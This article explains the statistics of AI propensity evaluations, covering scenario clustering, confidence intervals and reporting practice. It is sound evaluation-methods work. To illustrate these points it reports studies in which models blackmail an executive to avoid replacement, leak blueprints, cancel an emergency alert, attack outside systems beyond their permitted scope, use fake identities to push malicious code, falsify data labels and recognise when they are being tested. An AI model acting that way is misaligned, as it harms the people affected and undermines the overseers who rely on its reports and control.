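They report effects as odds ratios, because a rise from 1% to 5% is a much larger relative change than one from 50% to 54%. Doubling the odds raises a rate from 1% to about 2%, from 33% to 50%, or from 96% to 98%.

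The largest effects came from stated goals, goal conflicts, instructions against misaligned behaviour, and instructions about independence. UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, a summary of the study, puts the odds ratios for stated goals and goal conflicts at roughly 1.5. It says this roughly corresponds to multiplying the rate by 1.5, which is true only when the behaviour is rare. An odds ratio of 1.5 raises a 2% rate to about 3%, but a 50% rate only to 60%.

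Across 17 models, strategic factors accounted for slightly more than half of what the 12 factors explained, and for between 30% and 70% in most models. Six other models were excluded because their data were inconclusive. UK AISI acknowledges that a different choice of factors might have produced a different split. The researchers found no clear trend in the overall role of strategic factors as models became more capable, although more capable models seemed more sensitive to goal conflict.

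Whether the unsanctioned action would succeed made little difference. This is some evidence that the models weren't carefully weighing consequences, but Järviniemi and colleagues point out that they often conveyed this factor more subtly than the others; threats and goal conflicts, for example, often took up several paragraphs. An estimated effect is the effect of the particular text the researchers added or removed.

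That text can also make a test easier to recognise. In the Claude 4.5 models, goal conflict raised the odds that a model voiced a suspicion of being tested, at most doubling them. The researchers considered estimating the effect of such suspicion on unsanctioned behaviour, but their data didn't provide strong evidence about it.

### Six base scenarios and one shared effect

The 11 environments come from six base scenarios. Three are variations on a corporate email assistant, three on the Slack assistant, and two on a security analyst who reviews alerts. The other three each have their own base scenario. Some factors cover fewer base scenarios because the researchers couldn't vary every factor in every environment. They varied goal conflict in nine environments and threats in seven, and each set covers four base scenarios.

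The regressions that pool several environments have varying intercepts but not varying slopes, so each combination of model and environment has its own baseline, but each factor has a single effect across all the environments in the regression. To study strategic factors, the researchers fitted a separate regression for each model, so effects could differ between models. To study trends, they pooled all the models in a capability group as well as all the environments.

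The researchers gave each environment a weight of 1/√n, where n is the number of environments built from the same base scenario, to keep near-duplicates from dominating. The three email environments together count about 1.7 times as much as an environment with its own base scenario. But the researchers kept the total weight of the data unchanged, so the regression still treats the data as hundreds of thousands of independent runs. The weights change the estimate but don't widen its interval to account for having only six base scenarios.

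Järviniemi and colleagues call this reweighting somewhat unprincipled and describe a better model in a footnote. In that model, a system's sensitivity to a factor varies between environments around an average, so all the runs from one environment count as only one data point about the average, however many there are. This is a varying-slope model, which hierarchical software such as HiBayES can fit. They didn't use this model because they would have needed many more environments to get narrow intervals.

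That explanation means that the narrow intervals depend on assuming that the effect is the same in every story. Suppose that the odds ratio for goal conflict is typically 1.5, and that its logarithm varies between stories with a standard deviation of 0.5 (an invented figure). With four stories and unlimited runs of each, a typical 95% interval for the average odds ratio would extend from about 0.7 to 3.3.

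### Consistent directions, changing sizes

In one analysis that doesn't assume a shared effect, Järviniemi and colleagues fitted a separate regression to each of the 253 combinations of model and environment. Of the statistically significant effects of stated goals and goal conflicts, 92% were increases in unsanctioned behaviour, as expected. The effects of threats and private reasoning were less consistent, and those of human review and the chance of success were less consistent still. The researchers conclude that the 92% figure suggests a general propensity rather than a coincidence of particular models or environments.

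The evidence that the effect holds across models is good, since the models came from four companies. The evidence across environments is weaker, because testing 23 models on the same story still covers only one story. If chance decided the direction of the effect in each story, all four stories with goal conflict would go the expected way one time in 16. The 92% also excludes cases without a significant effect. In 74 of the 253 combinations, the judge found no unsanctioned behaviour in any run, so those combinations provide almost no evidence about direction. This was the case for GPT-5 in ten of the 11 environments.

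The sizes of the effects were less stable than their directions. In one environment, a user asks the model to send an email opposing a purchase of computer chips, and failing to send it counts as unsanctioned. The Claude 4.5 models almost always complied when there was no goal conflict. With a conflict, they often asked the user for clarification first. The researchers say this may have a harmless explanation, since a more contentious request gives an assistant more reason to check.

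They reran the analysis without this environment and three others in which the behaviour was ambiguous. For the more capable half of the models, the effects of stated goals and goal conflicts became much smaller, and strategic factors explained substantially less of the behaviour. Most other effects, and the consistency of their directions, hardly changed. The apparent trend towards greater sensitivity to goal conflict therefore depends heavily on one environment. A varying-slope model would have treated that environment as one unusual draw from a population of environments.

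The four environments excluded in this check include all three that had a base scenario to themselves, so the remaining seven come from only three base scenarios. The check can still show that one environment had a large influence, but not whether the smaller or larger effect is more typical.

### More environments

Järviniemi and colleagues say that the small number of essentially different environments is a major limit on the strength of their evidence, and the calculations above support this. They attribute the shortage mainly to their design, because few stories can meaningfully accommodate all 12 factors. A member of the team explains in a personal post, *Methodology for inferring propensities of LLMs*, that building environments was laborious and "thus our sample sizes were limited". Since the study had over 600,000 runs, "sample sizes" must refer to the number of environments.

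Studying fewer factors would make new environments easier to write. For a claim about goal conflict, 20 stories that vary only that factor, even with a small fraction of the runs, would be better evidence than six stories that vary 12 factors.

Language models can also write the scenarios. Ruan and colleagues varied four factors (a long-term goal, pressure, hints and oversight) in SchemeArena's 400 generated scenarios, and found that explicit long-term goals had the strongest effect on scheming. If effects varied as much as in the invented data, an average effect estimated from 400 independent scenarios would have a standard error below one point. But the SchemeArena filter ran every draft with a goal present, so scenarios in which a goal makes a large difference were more likely to pass, and the estimated effect of goals is probably too large for scenarios in general.

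The post from the AISI team member suggests judging such research by how well it predicts behaviour in environments held back from the analysis. Even a small study can try this by leaving out one scenario at a time. In the invented data, the average effect in scenarios B to E is 8 points, which poorly predicts the 40-point effect in scenario A.

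## Checking and reporting a result

Most people who rely on a propensity evaluation didn't run it. They see a percentage in the news or in a system card (the safety report that a developer publishes with a model) and have to judge what it is evidence for. These steps cover most cases:

1. Find the sentence that states the conclusion. Decide whether it is about the existence of a behaviour, a fixed set of scenarios or a wider population.
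2. Count the stories, the variants of each story and the rollouts of each variant, separately for each model.
3. Find out how the evaluators chose the scenarios, including how many drafts they discarded and which models they revised the drafts on.
4. Look for the rate in each scenario, which is often in a chart or an appendix.
5. For a population claim, average the scenario rates and calculate a t interval from the differences between them.
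6. Compare the conclusion with the interval for that kind of claim.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra took control of a simulated company network in every completed run of a test by UK AISI. One network is enough to show that the models can do this. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against taking the test as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. That claim covers a whole population of networks, so supporting it would require testing many of them.

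### When only a pooled percentage is public

Suppose the evaluator had published only that the model misbehaved in 33.6% of 500 rollouts, split equally among the scenarios. For that fixed set of scenarios, a reader can safely use the naive interval of 29.5% to 37.7%, because it is wider than necessary.

For a population claim, the reader also needs the number of scenarios, k. Squaring a number between 0 and 1 never makes it larger, so the squared scenario rates add up to at most kP, where P is the pooled rate. Therefore

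Σ(p̂ᵢ − P)² ≤ kP(1 − P)

and the clustered standard error, including the correction for few scenarios, is at most √[P(1 − P)/(k − 1)]. It reaches this limit when every scenario has a rate of 0% or 100%. For a pooled rate of 33.6%, the limits are:

| Scenarios | Largest possible standard error (points) | Widest possible t interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23.6 | 0% to 99% |
| 10 | 15.7 | 0% to 69% |
| 50 | 6.7 | 20% to 47% |
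| 500 | 2.1 | 29.4% to 37.8% |

If an evaluator publishes k, the number of scenarios, readers can put a limit on the effect of clustering knowing only that number. The limit is useless with five scenarios but supports a rough claim with 50.

The pooled rate also limits how the misbehaviour can be distributed across scenarios. Five rates that average 33.6% add up to 168 percentage points, so at most three can be 50% or higher, and at least one must be 33.6% or higher. But the reader still can't tell whether two scenarios produced nearly all the misbehaviour, as in the invented data, or all five had similar rates. If k is missing too, the percentage describes only the scenarios the evaluators happened to run.

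### Anthropic's agentic misalignment study

The 96% blackmail rate for Claude Opus 4 comes from Anthropic's 2025 study of agentic misalignment, its term for when models independently and intentionally choose harmful actions. Anthropic gave 16 models the role of Alex, the email agent that can blackmail an executive over an affair. In a second scenario, Alex can leak a military contractor's blueprints to a competitor. In a third, which Anthropic calls extremely contrived, the executive is trapped in a server room and Alex can cancel the emergency alert.

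Anthropic also varied the motive. The model could face replacement, have a goal that conflicted with the company's new direction, or both. Each rate in the table comes from 100 samples of one prompt.

| Story and motive | Claude Opus 4 | GPT-4.1 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail, with replacement and goal conflict | 96% | 80% | 65% |
| Blackmail, with replacement only | 86% | 0% | 1% |
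| Espionage, with goal conflict only | 57% | 99% | 4% |
| Cancelled alert, with replacement and goal conflict | 65% | 54% | 0% |

The headline rates are fairly precise for the exact prompt used. The Wilson intervals are 90% to 98% for Opus 4 and 71% to 87% for GPT-4.1, so Opus 4 blackmailed more often in this scenario. But GPT-4.1 leaked the blueprints far more often, so the blackmail result doesn't show which model is more prone to misbehaviour in general.

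An interval calculated across stories should use the same motive in each. With both motives present, Opus 4's rates were 96% for blackmail, 96% for espionage and 65% for the cancelled alert. The average is 86%, and the t interval runs from 41% to 100%. Even this interval is too narrow, because three stories about the same email agent are hardly independent draws.

Small changes within a story also had large effects. Anthropic ran the espionage story on Opus 4 with eight different goals, and the leak rate ranged from 2% to 84%. The lowest rate came from the goal of letting ethical principles guide all decisions. The main experiments used the goal of serving American interests, which gave the third-highest rate, 57%.

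These eight rates are enough to estimate an intraclass correlation from real misbehaviour data. The analysis-of-variance formula gives a ρ of about 0.35 between samples with the same goal, so the 800 samples have an effective size of about 23. The average leak rate is 34.5%, with a naive interval of 31% to 38%. A t interval that treats the goals as draws from a wider population is 10% to 59%. The eight goals form four opposed pairs, so they aren't really independent either. Both intervals apply only to this one story.

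Anthropic reports that it repeatedly revised the prompts to make harmful behaviour by Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Opus 4 more likely, and that it wrote the stories so that blackmail or leaking seemed to be the only way to succeed. The 96% rate for Opus 4 therefore comes from a prompt tuned on that model. Nobody tuned the prompt on GPT-4.1, so its 80% rate is in one respect better evidence, and any comparison between the two rates is biased against Claude.

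Anthropic also concludes that threats and goal conflicts caused the misbehaviour, because when it removed both, no model blackmailed anyone and the only leak was a single sample from Llama 4 Maverick. For the reasons Järviniemi and colleagues give, part of this sharp drop is expected when the motive is removed from a prompt that someone had tuned with it in place. However, the other seven goals weren't part of the main experiments, and each still produced some leaks. This is decent evidence that goal conflict matters in the espionage story beyond one lucky wording.

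Another Anthropic experiment is harder to interpret. Anthropic told Opus 4 that it was in either an evaluation or a real deployment, and asked it to decide which before acting. Across 500 samples, the model blackmailed in 55.1% of those where it said the situation was real and 6.5% of those where it said it was being tested. Anthropic infers that its tests may underestimate real misbehaviour. But the model sorted the samples into these groups itself, so whatever led it to call a situation real may also have made blackmail more likely. Anthropic adds that a model's stated reasoning may not reflect how it reached its decision. The effect of the notice is clearer, because even if every undecided sample had ended in blackmail, the overall rate would have been 30%, compared with at least 86% in the versions without the notice.

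None of this undermines the claim that the behaviour occurs, since every one of the 16 models leaked documents in at least some samples. The measured rates also hold for the exact prompts tested, but the statement that models "consistently chose harm over failure" is too strong even for those prompts, because some rates in the table are near zero. The results don't support a claim about how often these models would misbehave in other companies, and Anthropic doesn't make one. It points out that real deployments offer more alternatives, and that the models may have used the important facts because the prompts put them all side by side. It also says that it had seen no such behaviour in real deployments.

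Results that show no misbehaviour on these prompts need the same care. Llama 4 Maverick never blackmailed with the standard prompt, so the 95% upper bound on its blackmail rate for that prompt is 3%. After a small addition to the text, it blackmailed in 12% of samples. *Teaching Claude why* reports no blackmail in Claude models since Haiku 4.5. The drop from 96% is real, but it was measured in one story. That story has also been public since 2025, so newer models may have learned about it in training.

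### Ten runs in AISI's cyber tests

In July 2026, AISI tested seven models on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for measuring hacking ability. It deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of the 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer, who refused the code.

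Dividing the 19 actions by the 122 runs gives a misleading percentage, because one run can contain several actions. The share of runs with at least one action, 10 of 122, is also misleading because it pools seven models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). The remaining five models took none in their combined 44 runs. An exact test that treats runs as independent gives a p-value of about 0.02 for the difference between Mythos 5 and Sol.

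But the runs weren't independent, even given the range. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with accounts and other material that later agents found and used. OpenAI (2026) says Sol reused an access token during the incident that another lab's agent had left in public. The two-stage model assumes that each run starts afresh, but here earlier runs had changed the environment of later ones. AISI says the actions came mainly from a single sustained line of activity by one agent, with a handful of related actions elsewhere. The ten runs might therefore amount to only a few independent events, and the difference between the two models could depend largely on which agent started first.

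The number of scenarios is small on any count. In its post, AISI describes one challenge that it ran 122 times, but also mentions two ranges. The technical paper mentions two challenges in a passage quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog. AISI doesn't say in the post how the ten runs were divided between them. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task without exceeding its scope. AISI notes that this doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because some agents did the same with the correct instructions.

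AISI's conclusion fits this evidence. It says that the behaviour was possible, sustained and new, and that it can't yet say how likely it is in other contexts. As an existence claim, this is stronger than the blackmail result, because the agents acted on real people. (AISI is still unsure how far the agents understood that.)

### Simulated attacks by GPT-6 Astra

AISI then built a propensity test modelled on such incidents, described in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). Language models simulated the whole environment, so the tested model couldn't affect any real system. The tested model had to solve a difficult cybersecurity challenge, and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. AISI recorded whether the model attacked outside targets, for example by planting malicious code in someone else's software.

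OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports such behaviour in 60 of 499 samples (12%) when the instructions didn't mention internet access. When AISI ruled out internet access more explicitly, the count fell to 2 of 500. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives a different set of AISI results, in which Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none.

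Neither account explains why one rate is 12% and the other 29.2%. A narrower definition of the outcome can't be the whole reason, since completed attacks have the higher rate. The two figures may come from different sets of runs. Sol's 6.3% can't be a simple count out of 500, because 31 runs would give 6.2% and 32 would give 6.4%.

Neither account says how many distinct challenges lie behind the percentages, either. AISI published a separate testing report, and a reader should look for the number there before generalising. The number makes a large difference to what the 12% could mean for other challenges of this kind:

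| Distinct challenges (assumed) | Widest possible t interval around 12% |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0% to 57% |
| 10 | 0% to 37% |
| 50 | 3% to 21% |
| 499 | 9% to 15% |

The effect of the instructions is easier to establish. If both versions used the same challenges, stating explicit limits cut the rate of attacks on outside targets in those challenges by a factor of about 30, far more than chance variation between runs could explain. Any report that Astra attacks outside targets in 12% of runs therefore has to include the wording of the instructions.

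Some of the other percentages have different denominators. For example, Astra considered the permitted scope in 100% of the reasoning that AISI examined on this point, but that figure doesn't apply to all 499 samples because AISI examined a subset of runs that were more likely to lead to attacks.

More challenges of the same kind wouldn't resolve the main doubt, which is whether Astra would behave the same way on real systems. Astra often considered that its environment might be simulated, and AISI doesn't know how much this influenced its actions. If Astra attacks only when it correctly recognises a simulation, the results are much weaker evidence about real systems. AISI has begun follow-up experiments on this question.

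The system card also contains an extreme case of many rollouts in one scenario. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, ran Astra 10,000 times on a simulated research task about the welfare of AI models, and Astra falsified data labels in 17 runs. The rate for this task is almost certainly between 0.1% and 0.3%. GPT-5.6 Sol falsified labels in 36 of 100 runs, so the models clearly differ on this task. But all 10,000 runs cover just one task, out of six environments. Apollo says the low rates it found for Astra are not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way, because Astra often recognised the tests and time was limited.

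### What to report

Evaluators could spare readers most of this detective work with a short table. For the invented dataset, it would look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Counts | 5 stories, 1 variant of each, 100 rollouts per variant |
| Rate per scenario | A 96%, B 60%, C 10%, D 2%, E 0% |
| Target of inference | These five scenarios: 33.6% (31% to 36%). Scenarios the same author might write: 33.6% (0% to 87%) |
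| Intraclass correlation | 0.70 (0.45 to 0.95), with scenarios as clusters |
| Interval method | Fixed-set formula for the first interval; t with 4 degrees of freedom for the second |
| Selection history | Drafts written, drafts discarded and why, models used for revision |
| Released data | One row per rollout, with model, story, variant, condition and score |

Selection history is the hardest item for readers to reconstruct. OpenAI's system card gives some of it, for example that OpenAI built two of its tests after Astra's training was complete. It also reports that OpenAI repeatedly revised another test, in which agents find a message board with improper instructions, to elicit the behaviour. Sol followed the instructions in 52% of samples and Astra in none. The description doesn't specify which model OpenAI used for the revisions. If it was Sol, the test was tuned to elicit the behaviour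 from Sol, and the comparison makes Astra look better than it should.

Releasing scores should rarely be a security problem. Transcripts of cyber tests may reveal methods of attack, but a file that lists only the story number, variant number and score (0 or 1) for each rollout does not. That file is enough to recompute every interval in the table. Anthropic released the code for its blackmail and espionage experiments, which also lets other researchers write new stories in the same format.

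### The published template for clean results

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* proposes a longer, 22-field template for tests that find no harm. A preliminary review of nine public documents from AI developers found only one result that gave a harm rate with an exact numerator and denominator. None of the documents reported how strongly the outcomes were correlated.

Like the table above, the template has fields for the unit of analysis, the number of trials, the number of harmful outcomes, the responses per prompt and ρ. It has no field for the rate in each scenario, the number of discarded drafts or the uncertainty in ρ. Evaluators can either estimate ρ from the run or use an upper bound. They can't estimate ρ from a clean run, so they would need an upper bound from another source.

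The template has one field that the shorter list should borrow. It asks how often the same procedure elicits harm from a positive control, which is a model known to be capable of the harm. Call that rate q₁, and call the rate for a model of acceptable risk q₀. After n independent clean trials, the odds that the tested model is of the dangerous kind are multiplied by

[(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]ⁿ

Suppose that a control model trained to misbehave does so in half of an evaluator's scenarios, and an acceptable model in a tenth of them. Five clean scenarios then multiply the odds that the tested model is like the control, rather than the acceptable model, by (0.5/0.9)⁵, or about 0.05, which is quite strong evidence from so few scenarios. If both models misbehaved equally often, the clean result wouldn't change the odds. Each scenario counts as one trial, because repeated rollouts of the same scenario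 aren't independent. For the same reason, the paper counts an expert's whole series of attacks as one trial if each attack builds on the last. The calculation also fails if the tested model recognises the evaluation and the control doesn't.

The template includes both the exact Clopper-Pearson confidence bound on the actual counts and a separate bound from a model of the clustering. This keeps evaluators from putting the effective sample size into the Clopper-Pearson formula, a shortcut the paper warns against. With that shortcut, the invented data would become 2.4 misbehaving trials out of 7.1, which no experiment could produce. Rounding to 2 out of 7 gives an interval of 4% to 71%, and rounding to 3 out of 7 gives 10% to 82%. Some software accepts the fractions and returns an interval without warning.

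Using the effective sample size in the Clopper-Pearson formula causes a larger problem than rounding. The effective sample size matches the variance of clustered data, but the formula uses the probability of every possible count. If each of five scenarios always or never triggers the behaviour, the total over 500 rollouts can only be 0, 100, 200, 300, 400 or 500, and seven independent trials don't reproduce that pattern. The shortcut also treats the rough estimate of 7.1 as exact. An evaluator can still report the effective sample size to describe how much the rollouts repeat each other, and calculate the interval from the scenario rates.
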